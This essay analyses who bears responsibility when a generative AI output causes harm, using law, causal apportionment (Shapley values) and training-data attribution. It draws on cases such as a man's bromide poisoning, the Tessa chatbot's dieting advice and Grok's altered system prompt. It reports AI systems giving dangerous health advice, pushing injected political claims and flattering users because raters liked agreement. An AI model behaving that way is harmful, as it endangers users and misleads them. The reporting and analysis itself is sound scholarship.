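# Who is responsible for a harmful AI output: the script, the training data, the prompt or the model

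## How an AI output is made, and what it means to be responsible for it

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text, images or speech in response to a request. When an output defames, injures or deceives someone, a court or anyone else trying to judge the case fairly has to decide who is responsible for the harm. Nearly every output depends on the work of several people. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, and the deployer, which may be the same company, offers a service built on it. The user writes the request, or prompt. The training data comes from people who wrote the texts and made the images, most of whom never learn that their work contributed to a given answer.

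A medical case shows how these contributions mix. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department saying that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online for three months. Bromide is poisonous when it builds up in the body. His bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal, he was hallucinating, and he spent three weeks in the hospital before he recovered.

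The script, the training data, the prompt and the model all contributed to the answer he read. The idea that bromide can replace chloride, which holds for some purposes such as cleaning, very likely came from chemistry texts in the training data. The man supplied the prompt, along with a plan he had formed from his own reading. OpenAI, which develops and deploys ChatGPT, supplied the model, whose training made such a reply probable, and the script, meaning the standing instructions that a deployer places before every conversation and any fixed warnings. Nobody can now say how much each one mattered, because the physicians never had the chat log. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, its reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask about the purpose, which they presume a medical professional would have done.

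When a reporter asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to service terms under which ChatGPT is not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), a former pastor in Florida sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment before a nearly fatal blood clot in the lung. The company responded with a similar defense, that the chatbot is no substitute for medical professionals.

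### From training data to finished answer

The process begins when the developer's staff decide which web pages, books and other material to collect, what to throw out and in what proportions to mix the rest. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) points out that people exercise control at every step of building an AI product, from choosing the data to testing and tuning. The staff can foresee broadly what a collection will lead to. For example, a model trained on a lot of chemistry and a lot of amateur diet advice will be able to reproduce both. But the staff cannot foresee which passage will affect which answer. The author of a chemistry page can foresee even less, because they wrote it for readers who wanted to know about chemistry.

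Training turns this collection into a model, which is a very large set of numbers (its parameters) and a program that uses them to estimate how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. A computer takes a passage from the data, compares the model's estimate with the word that actually comes next, and computes a penalty. If the model gave that word a probability of p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that penalty, and repeats this across trillions of words. The developer chooses this objective, the size and structure of the model, and when to stop training, but no one at the company writes down what the model should output about bromide. Predicting a widespread falsehood in the data lowers the penalty just as predicting a widespread truth does, so the developer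 can foresee that the model will sometimes produce fluent errors.

A model fresh from this stage continues text well but answers questions unreliably, so the developer tunes it with human feedback. People grade or compare sample answers under the developer's guidelines. Engineers train a second model to predict those grades, then train the first model further so that its answers score higher. This tuning determines whether the model learns to warn about toxic substances or ask what a chemical is for. The developer has fairly direct control over the general character of the answers at this point, and it can test for whole classes of failure before release. It can also foresee side effects, such as a model that flatters because its raters liked being agreed with. Prompts unlike anything the raters or testers tried are harder to anticipate.

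The deployer writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that might tell the model to act as a nutrition coach, keep answers short or send anyone with symptoms to a doctor. These instructions make some replies more likely and others less, but they don't fix the exact words. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how others will use them, while deployers, who are often smaller and less technically capable, adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. A deployer that offers a diet chatbot can foresee that people with eating disorders will use it, however little it knows about the model.

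Many services also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a company's own files for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The deployer usually decides whether to use it and where to search, and can foresee that an open web search will pick up some false or malicious pages. The people who write those pages control their content and can change it at any time.

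The prompt comes next. Reed and colleagues observe that users understand their own purposes best but may know nothing of the defects that people further up the chain have found. The man with the bromide knew that he meant to eat it, though nobody can say whether he typed that. Earlier messages in a conversation also shape later replies, which is one reason the physicians could not reconstruct the one he received. A user who sets out to extract something harmful can foresee the result, but a user with an innocent question often cannot. The person harmed may also be someone who took no part in producing the answer, such as the subject of a false accusation.

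From all this text, the model computes a probability for every possible next word. The software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The developer or deployer can set how strongly the draw favors the most likely words. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers that no person chose.

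Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares making a language model to making dice. Someone who makes a die that can only land one way knows the result, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the odds. A language model is in effect a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose odds the developer shaped. The comparison is useful because odds can be known. The chance that a fair die lands on a named face five times in a row is one in 7,776, so one gambler is unlikely to see it in five rolls, but a casino should expect it to happen. ChatGPT handles over 20 billion messages a week by Hilbert's figures, so a kind of dangerous reply that turned up once in a million messages would turn up about 20,000 times a week. A developer that cannot predict any single answer can therefore still be nearly certain that answers of that kind will reach people.

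The last step is filters, separate programs that score the prompt, the draft answer or both, and block or replace anything that scores above a threshold. The developer or deployer who sets the threshold chooses between two kinds of error. A strict filter blocks a student's chemistry homework question, and a loose one lets the bromide answer through. They can measure both error rates on test cases, but not on questions nobody has thought to ask.

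### Causing, being to blame and being liable

"Responsible" can mean several things, and people arguing about AI often switch between them. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) separates causal, moral and liability responsibility, along with the responsibility that comes with a role, such as a doctor's toward patients. People cause a harm if they contribute to it. They are to blame if they contribute through a fault, which generally means that they knew or should have known better and could have acted otherwise. They are liable if they owe the injured person a legal remedy, usually money. One kind of responsibility often exists without another. Someone who wrote a chemistry page may be among the causes of the poisoning without being to blame. An employer may be liable for an employee's careless driving without having done anything wrong, and a company that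 deserves blame may owe nothing because a statute protects it.

Most of the relevant legal claims are torts, civil wrongs for which the injured person can sue. The most common is *negligence*, which is careless conduct that harms someone to whom the defendant owed a *duty* to take reasonable care. A *breach* of that duty is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the defendant's position. The breach must be a *but-for cause* of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. It must also be a *proximate cause*, meaning that it is connected closely enough to the harm to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible. To decide this, courts often ask whether harm of that kind was foreseeable. Under *strict liability*, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. For example, someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a person, even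 if the cage was well built.

The but-for test rules out few possible causes in a case like the poisoning, because there would have been no answer without the man's question and no bromide without the online seller. OpenAI's omission of a warning may pass the test too, if a warning would have stopped him. The outcome therefore depends mostly on foreseeability, which depends heavily on how one describes the harm. Abungu (2026), writing about US negligence law, expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular event. It is easy to foresee that a user will eat something toxic on the chatbot's advice, but not that a man will season his food with sodium bromide for three months.

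### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Two older worries lie behind the debate. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the first "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of this problem. In a responsibility void, people's actions combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The bromide case looks more like fragmentation, with the man responsible for a rash experiment on himself and OpenAI perhaps responsible for the missing warning.

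Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, responds to the problem by rejecting excuses that contribute to it. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is not a good excuse, because if it cleared one person it would clear all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore loosens the but-for test, so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary without any other sufficient act. Ignorance of the exact mistake is also no excuse if an official should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

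Thompson concedes that the faults found this way may add up to much less than the harm. He proposes naming particular people in advance to oversee an organization's structure, with the independence and knowledge to get it changed, so that everyone knows whom to blame after the next failure. That could work inside one AI company, but it is harder to see how it would work along a chain of separate firms. Reed and colleagues find that knowledge of risks often stays with the firm that has it, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when one firm's technology is combined with another's. A developer and its customers have no common superior who could appoint the overseer, so contracts or legislation would have to do it.

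The second worry is about control. *The responsibility gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. This works well for ordinary machines because the manual specifies what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for what happens while it runs to specification, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Matthias then imagined a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, learns which kinds are easy to cross, and uses them to choose a path that leads into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the fatal decision was based on data the vehicle gathered after landing. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and that this gap would widen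 as such machines spread.

Matthias's argument only partly fits chatbots. He worried most about machines that keep learning in use, but an ordinary chatbot's parameters stay fixed between releases, so the developer can test the same model that the public will get. His other reason, that people cannot tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it, still has force, although researchers can now interpret parts of some networks.

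Abungu replies in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that a harm can be foreseeable even when the path to it is novel or obscure, and that courts will put responsibility in the wrong place if they accept such a path as an excuse. Abungu and Matthias disagree about what kind of foresight matters. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of learning elevators run close to their best performance does not rule out a particular error. But negligence has never required predicting a particular error. A driver who speeds past a school can be negligent without knowing which child will step out. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might answer for selling such elevators without properly warning of the dangers, which concedes much of the point. I think this leaves a gap in blame for some individual outputs, and a much smaller one in liability.

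The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement on AI harms under English law defined AI to cover technology with an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited user control, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. The final version, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, came out in July 2026 and does not bind courts. It concludes that existing law can resolve most disputes over AI liability. It also concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026). Liability therefore still depends on foreseeability, and a claimant who loses to a developer on that point has to find someone else to sue. Matthias came to see this partly as a question of power, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing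 the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

Matthias concluded in 2004 that some errors belong to the machine and not to its designer or operator. Some mock jurors also put part of the blame on the AI. A court cannot act on that view, because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot own money, owe a debt or be a defendant. As the law firm Pinsent Masons noted, the English drafters started from this premise in their January draft. The position is the same in the United States and the European Union. Any share of a harm that one might assign to the AI must therefore fall on people or companies, and if none of them is liable, the victim bears the loss.

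## Finding out which contributor caused an output

Most claims fail unless the claimant can show that the defendant's contribution made a difference to the answer. In the bromide case, that would be hard to show without the chat log. An investigator with better records can study the conversation, run the system again under changed conditions, or try to trace the answer to the training data.

### Reading the logs

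A complete log of an answer includes the user's prompt and earlier messages, the system prompt in use at the time, the text of any documents the software retrieved, the exact model version, and the settings that control random word choice. If a filter replaced a draft, the log should include the draft too. The user normally sees only the conversation. The deployer can save most of the rest, but it must do so when the answer is generated, because web pages change and companies rewrite their system prompts.

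Sometimes the log is enough to identify the source. If a false accusation appears word for word in a web page that the software retrieved, it almost certainly came from there. If nothing in the log contains the accusation, the model generated it, and the dispute is then about the choices of the developer and the deployer. Old versions of the instructions can also help identify the cause. When xAI blamed changes to its chatbot Grok's instructions for offensive posts in 2025, outsiders could check that explanation only against dated copies.

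In harder cases, the log shows the inputs but not how each one affected the output. For example, a diet chatbot's system prompt might tell the model to keep its answers short. That instruction may have caused the model to leave out a warning about bromide, or the model might have left it out anyway.

### Running the system again

An investigator can find out which contributor caused an output by running the system again with one part changed. For example, she keeps the model, the settings and the retrieved documents fixed, replaces the deployer's system prompt with a plain one, and asks the same question many times, because the model draws its words at random. She should decide beforehand what counts as a harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is 1%, a hundred runs will produce none more than a third of the time. A thousand runs will usually produce between 4 and 16, which is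 still a rough estimate.

Suppose an investigator tests the script and the prompt together, comparing the deployer's script with a plain one and the user's prompt with a neutral question on the same subject. The harmful answer appears in 1% of runs with the plain script and neutral question, 5% with only the deployer's script, 10% with only the user's prompt, and 40% with both. Together, the deployer's script and the user's prompt raise the rate by 39 percentage points.

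The script alone raises the rate by 4 points and the prompt alone raises it by 9, which leaves 26 points of the 39-point rise unassigned. Measuring how much the rate falls when each part is removed from the full combination assigns too much. The rate falls by 30 points without the script and by 35 without the prompt, a total of 65. Neither method adds up to 39 because the script and the prompt interact. A script that tells the model to leave out warnings does little harm when the question is harmless, and a risky question does less harm when the model adds a warning. The 26 points appear only when both are present, so the first method leaves them out and the second counts them twice.

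In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the parts that produced it. To compute a part's *Shapley value*, one adds the parts one at a time, records how much the result changes when that part is added, and averages this change over every possible order.

| Order | Script's effect | Prompt's effect | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script first | 5 − 1 = 4 | 40 − 5 = 35 | 39 |
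| Prompt first | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 39 |
| Average | (4 + 30) ÷ 2 = 17 | (35 + 9) ÷ 2 = 22 | 39 |

The script gets 17 points and the prompt gets 22. Each score is the rise that contributor causes alone plus half of the additional 26 points the two cause together.

The experiment does not require an equal split of those 26 points. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US tort law, courts divide damages by causation as far as they can, and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez (2016) argue in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to these two steps. If a court thought the deployer twice as responsible as the user, the weighted version would give the script two thirds of the joint part, so the same runs would assign about 21 points to the script and 18 to the prompt.

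The shares also depend on whom the investigator lists as a contributor. So far the model has been part of the background. Suppose she adds it as a third contributor and compares it with another developer's model that never gives the harmful answer. Averaging over the six possible orders now gives the model about 16 of the 40 points, the prompt 13 and the script 11. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a party that commissions such a test has an incentive to pick the comparison that suits it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which discusses formal theories of cause in general, acknowledges that there is not necessarily one right way to model a situation.

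### Tracing an answer to the training data

An investigator can swap a script in seconds, but to test the effect of one web page in the training data, the developer would have to train the model again without that page. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small GPT-2 model without each of 50 training examples in turn. They repeated everything 50 times to average out the randomness of training, which took 2,550 training runs. Nobody could do this for every page a commercial model learned from.

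*Training data attribution* tries to estimate the result without retraining. The best-known methods use *influence functions*, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. The influence of a training passage z on an output z′ is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the training penalty, which is large when the model gives a text low probability. Its gradient on the passage, ∇L(z), has one number for each parameter, showing how the penalty would change if that parameter moved slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how steeply the average penalty over the training data curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H estimates how the parameters would shift if the passage had counted a little less in training. Combining this with ∇L(z′) gives the effect of that shift on the output. A large positive score means the output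 would be less likely without the passage.

The derivation assumes that training stopped at the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley in the loss surface. Developers rarely train a large model that far, and the loss surface around the final parameters can be flat or curve downward. H also has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so researchers have to approximate it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of these approximations in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a collection of text and another on the same collection without any of the sentences they could find that had a certain property. They kept the cases that only the first model got right, where the removed sentences had evidently made the difference, and checked whether the methods would pick out those sentences. For one point of grammar, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were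 of the right kind. For facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, the best result was 35%, and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. With the most consistent method, two thirds of the top sentences in the Wikipedia test mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

Retraining the Wikipedia model without the sentences that supported a fact lowered its accuracy on such facts by only 3.2 percentage points. The model could apparently get many of the answers from other text or by guessing well. An author whose page contains a false claim might therefore truthfully argue that the model would have repeated the claim without that page.

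The models in that study were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier test by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In that test, documents that supported the fact appeared in only 30 to 55% of cases, even among the 500 highest-ranked.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested attribution methods by teaching invented facts to a model with 4 billion parameters, so that they knew which documents each fact came from. One method found about 90% of the right documents when a single document stated each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 documents did. Another method's score fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents that resembled the question made the results worse. In many of these tests, ranking documents by the words they shared with the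 question worked better, partly because the invented names were easy to match.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to two features of the standard calculation. It averages over a whole document, although only a few words may carry the fact. It also gives almost no weight to words that the model predicts with confidence, as it does for a well-learned fact, because the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p as the probability p approaches 1. When they corrected for this and counted only the highest-scoring words, the share of right documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. But they tested the method on invented facts that they had added to a finished model, which is easier than finding where a model first picked up an old rumor among trillions of words.

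Other tools look for matching text and don't estimate influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the training data of the OLMo models, all of which their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes. The system sorts the data's 4.6 trillion tokens in advance to look up any phrase quickly. When the model gives an answer, the system finds the stretches that appear word for word in the data, keeps the long and unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how much they have in common with the whole conversation. The process takes about four and a half seconds.

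Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. Thousands of pages may contain the same phrase, and the model may have learned it from any of them or from none in particular. Matching can also miss a document that did cause the output, if the output paraphrases it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on computer code in which OLMoTrace did well on very short passages. It did much worse than a rival on passages of more than 15 tokens when the names in the code had changed, because each new name interrupts the match.

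If a long, distinctive passage in an output matches only one document, that is good evidence the words came from it. For an ordinary false statement, current tools can suggest documents worth reading, but their rankings are too unreliable to prove that a given author caused the statement. Sindlinger and colleagues list "unwarranted blame" among the risks of using influence functions to decide who was responsible for an output.

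### Degrees of responsibility

If fifty pages contain the same falsehood, removing any one of them may not change the output, so none of them would count as a cause under a strict but-for test. Thompson loosened that test for groups of officials. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, go further and assign each contribution a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contribution alone.

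Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one more switch could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six majority voters is already decisive and has a degree of 1. By the same rule, each of the fifty pages has a degree of 1/50 if any one of them would have been enough, and the script and the prompt each have a degree of 1 if a particular answer needed both.

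These degrees can add up to more than 1. After a 6–5 vote, the six majority voters each have a degree of 1, which makes a total of six, so a court could not use the numbers to divide a sum of money. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, by Ferey and Dehez, applies the Shapley value to cases with more causes than were needed to produce the harm. The contributors' Shapley values always add up to the whole. Each voter would get 1/11 after a unanimous vote, and each majority voter would get 1/6 after a 6–5 vote.

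Neither measure is about fault. Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew before acting. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible in the causal sense but not to blame, if he had no idea of the side effect. They add that what he should have known may matter more in law than what he did know. A judgment of fault also needs to consider a person's intentions and the alternatives they had, which these definitions deliberately leave out.

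In the worked example, the prompt's causal share is 22 points and the script's is 17, but these shares don't determine who is at fault. If the user asked an ordinary question in good faith, and the deployer's script told the model to leave out warnings in order to sound confident, the user would have the larger causal share and no fault. If the user instead spent an hour trying to get the harmful answer and the script was sensible, most of the fault would be the user's.

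A causal test can still help decide fault if it tests what a careful company would have done. Removing parts of the system can't show what a missing safeguard would have done, so the investigator can add one, such as a line telling the model to ask what a chemical is for, and run the system again. If the rate of harmful answers falls from 40% to 2%, a claimant has good evidence that a simple precaution would have prevented most of them. If it falls only to 38%, the missing line was probably not the cause, even if leaving it out was careless. For liability, this experiment is likely to be more useful than one that divides 39 percentage points among the contributors.

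### When the evidence is missing or out of reach

Even a perfect experiment measures only how often harmful answers occur, while the lawsuit is about one answer. The script in the example raised the rate from 10% to 40% for this user's prompt. Of every 40 harmful answers, at least 30 would not have appeared without the script, so the chance that it caused this one is at least 75%. That is enough for a US civil claim, where the claimant usually has to show that something is more likely than not. If the script had raised the rate from 30% to 40%, the same calculation would show only that the chance was at least 25%, and the claimant might lose although the script had certainly caused some of the harm across all users. Hilbert points to another approach, a US program that compensates people for radiation exposure if the odds are at least even that radiation caused their harm.

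The experiment also needs the same system that gave the answer. Developers regularly withdraw older models, so that version may no longer be available to the public by the time a case reaches court. Its successor may have different training and filters, so testing it shows little about what the older model would have done. A developer that keeps the old parameters can still run the model, but a claimant has to get a court to order it. Even then, the output is hard to reproduce exactly because it can vary with how the computers group users' requests.

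The claimant usually needs the logs as well, and may need a court order to get them, as happened in the copyright litigation over ChatGPT. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organizations joined in. They wanted records of ChatGPT's answers to find out how often it reproduced their articles, and agreed to a sample of 20 million conversations. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI changed its position in October 2025 and offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. On November 7, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

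OpenAI (2025) objected that producing the 20 million conversations would be one of the largest transfers of private personal information a federal court had ever approved. It wrote that, by the publishers' own account, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claims. The privacy concern is serious, because people tell chatbots things they would not want a newspaper's lawyers to read. But measuring how often ChatGPT copies articles requires also counting the conversations in which it does not, and a keyword search run by OpenAI might miss paraphrases. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

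In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing the company of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment in early November.

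The 20 million logs also covered only part of the chain. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, observes that the order applied to ChatGPT's outputs and not the training data. The court also accepted OpenAI's own tool for removing personal details, so the company that held the evidence also edited it. Outsiders sometimes don't need disclosure. In the German case *GEMA v. OpenAI*, prompting the public chatbot was enough to show that the model had memorized song lyrics. This method works for a text the claimant already has, but not for a single conversation whose log no longer exists.

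Few victims could fight for evidence on this scale. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). Someone who has spent three weeks in the hospital after following a chatbot's advice is unlikely to have that much money, and the award might not cover the cost of the experts. Hilbert proposes shifting the burden of proof when a system causes a kind of harm that its makers could foresee. A court would presume a defect, and the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The EU's new product liability rules partly do this by letting courts order disclosure and presume a defect in certain cases. A company facing such a presumption would have a strong reason to keep its logs and old models, since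 it would need them for its defense.

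## Scripts, system prompts and personas written by people

The script is usually the easiest contribution to examine, because someone wrote it down and a court can order the company to hand it over. Its author's responsibility depends largely on how much the script determines the output.

A person writes every word of a canned reply, and the software sends it whenever a message meets some rule, such as containing the word "refund." The author is responsible if the reply is false or dangerous, but can't know which messages will trigger it. A template is a fixed sentence with blanks, like a bank's automatic message about a customer's balance. Its author is responsible for the sentence, and whoever maintains the database is responsible for the number.

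A system prompt makes some answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and some instructions have much more effect than others. "Tell anyone who asks about doses to call a pharmacist" determines most of an answer, while "be friendly" determines almost nothing. A persona is a set of instructions telling the model to reply as a character with a name, a manner and perhaps a life story. It often leaves the most open, because the model has to work out how the character would respond to things the author never thought of. Companies write some personas, and users write others for themselves or for strangers to talk to. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok offers users who report being under 18 a single companion, a red panda called Good Rudi, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*.

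Hilbert would grade each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable its results were, and a narrow script scores high on both. Someone who writes a canned reply has read the words the user will see and can prevent the harm by deleting one line. Causation is also easy to prove, since the sentence would almost never appear without that line. Someone who writes a broad instruction can truthfully say that thousands of different answers would have complied with it, and that the model, the training data and the prompt determined which one the user received.

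### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders. A team that included the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft built it on the platform of X2AI (now Cass), with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit. Tessa led users through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise and bingeing. The team wrote the replies in advance because, Fitzsimmons-Craft later said, AI wasn't ready for these users.

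Even fixed replies sometimes did harm. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a review of more than 150,000 messages between the chatbot Tessa and its 2,409 users. Tessa asked one user when she had felt best about her body, and she answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." The stock reply called it "awesome" that she could recall a moment of confidence and promised to help her feel that good more often. The team knew in advance what the reply would say but had not foreseen that it would follow such a message. They replaced most of the general praise with neutral wording and used software to choose a prewritten response based on the tone of the user's message. In the next 26,305 lines of user comments, they found only a few minor errors.

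*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was ever rule-based, because of this tone-detecting software. But software that chooses among sentences people have written can only choose badly, not invent a diet. The reviewing took at most 60 hours over six months. At that pace, reading one week of ChatGPT's messages would take about 200,000 people working full time, so a company that lets a model write the replies has to review them mostly with software and by sampling.

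*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) describes a randomized trial of the scripted chatbot Tessa. Researchers assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concern about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group, by about 0.2 standard deviations at three and six months, a small effect. The chatbot group's odds of not developing an eating disorder were 2.4 times as high as the waiting list's at three months and 2.1 times as high at six. Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had taken on the ideal of thinness. The waiting list received nothing comparable, so the trial can't show how much the particular script mattered, but it gave NEDA a reason to offer that script to the public.

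NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass made a "systems upgrade" that included a generative AI question-and-answer feature. The trial had not tested this version. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. After she asked for more detail, it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Gizmodo reported that Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar advice. NEDA, which was closing its human helpline at the time, took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA her screenshots.

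NEDA first suggested that "bad actors" had tricked the chatbot, according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, although Maxwell had asked an ordinary question. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming" and that nobody had told NEDA of the change. Michiel Rauws, who runs Cass, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Yet Thompson had quoted him wondering how "a closed system" could have produced such content.

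They also disagreed about earlier complaints. In October 2022 NEDA forwarded screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over chips. Rauws said this text was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. People can therefore dispute who wrote even a prewritten reply if nobody records who added it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable generated answer early in 2023, but Thompson didn't know which incident he meant.

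The psychologists who wrote the script have the strongest defense, because it did not contain the diet advice and they did not add the generator. Most of the blame seems to belong to Cass, which added the generator and could have tested it on the questions that people with eating disorders ask. A fixed script was still a practical choice. Two years later, *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomized trial of another rule-based chatbot for eating disorders. NEDA's share of the blame depends partly on what it knew. If Rauws is right about the complaint in early 2023, NEDA had reason to ask why a supposedly fixed chatbot was producing new answers.

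The contract can settle which of the two organizations ultimately pays, but a visitor harmed by the advice never signed it. She saw a chatbot that NEDA offered on its own website, much as Air Canada did when a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. She also can't tell which sentences a psychologist wrote and which a model generated, so the tested script makes the untested generated text look safer than it is.

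### The changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, which replies to posts on Musk's social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an edit that someone had made to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The edit directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic," which xAI said violated company policy. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, xAI had reversed the edit by the time it explained this on May 16. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted that xAI did not reveal who was responsible.

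An instruction that names both the topic and the response is close to a canned reply, so the person who wrote it is plainly to blame if they meant to spread a falsehood. xAI called the edit unauthorized, but that matters more to its dispute with the employee than to anyone the posts harmed. xAI decided who could edit the prompt and how to check their edits, and it admitted that the editor had got around its review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, so the company had prior warning. A claimant could therefore argue that xAI itself was careless, whether or not the employee had authority to make the edit. xAI might also be vicariously liable for the employee's own wrong, depending on how closely the edit was connected to the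 job. If an outsider had broken in and made the edit, a claimant could argue only that xAI was careless.

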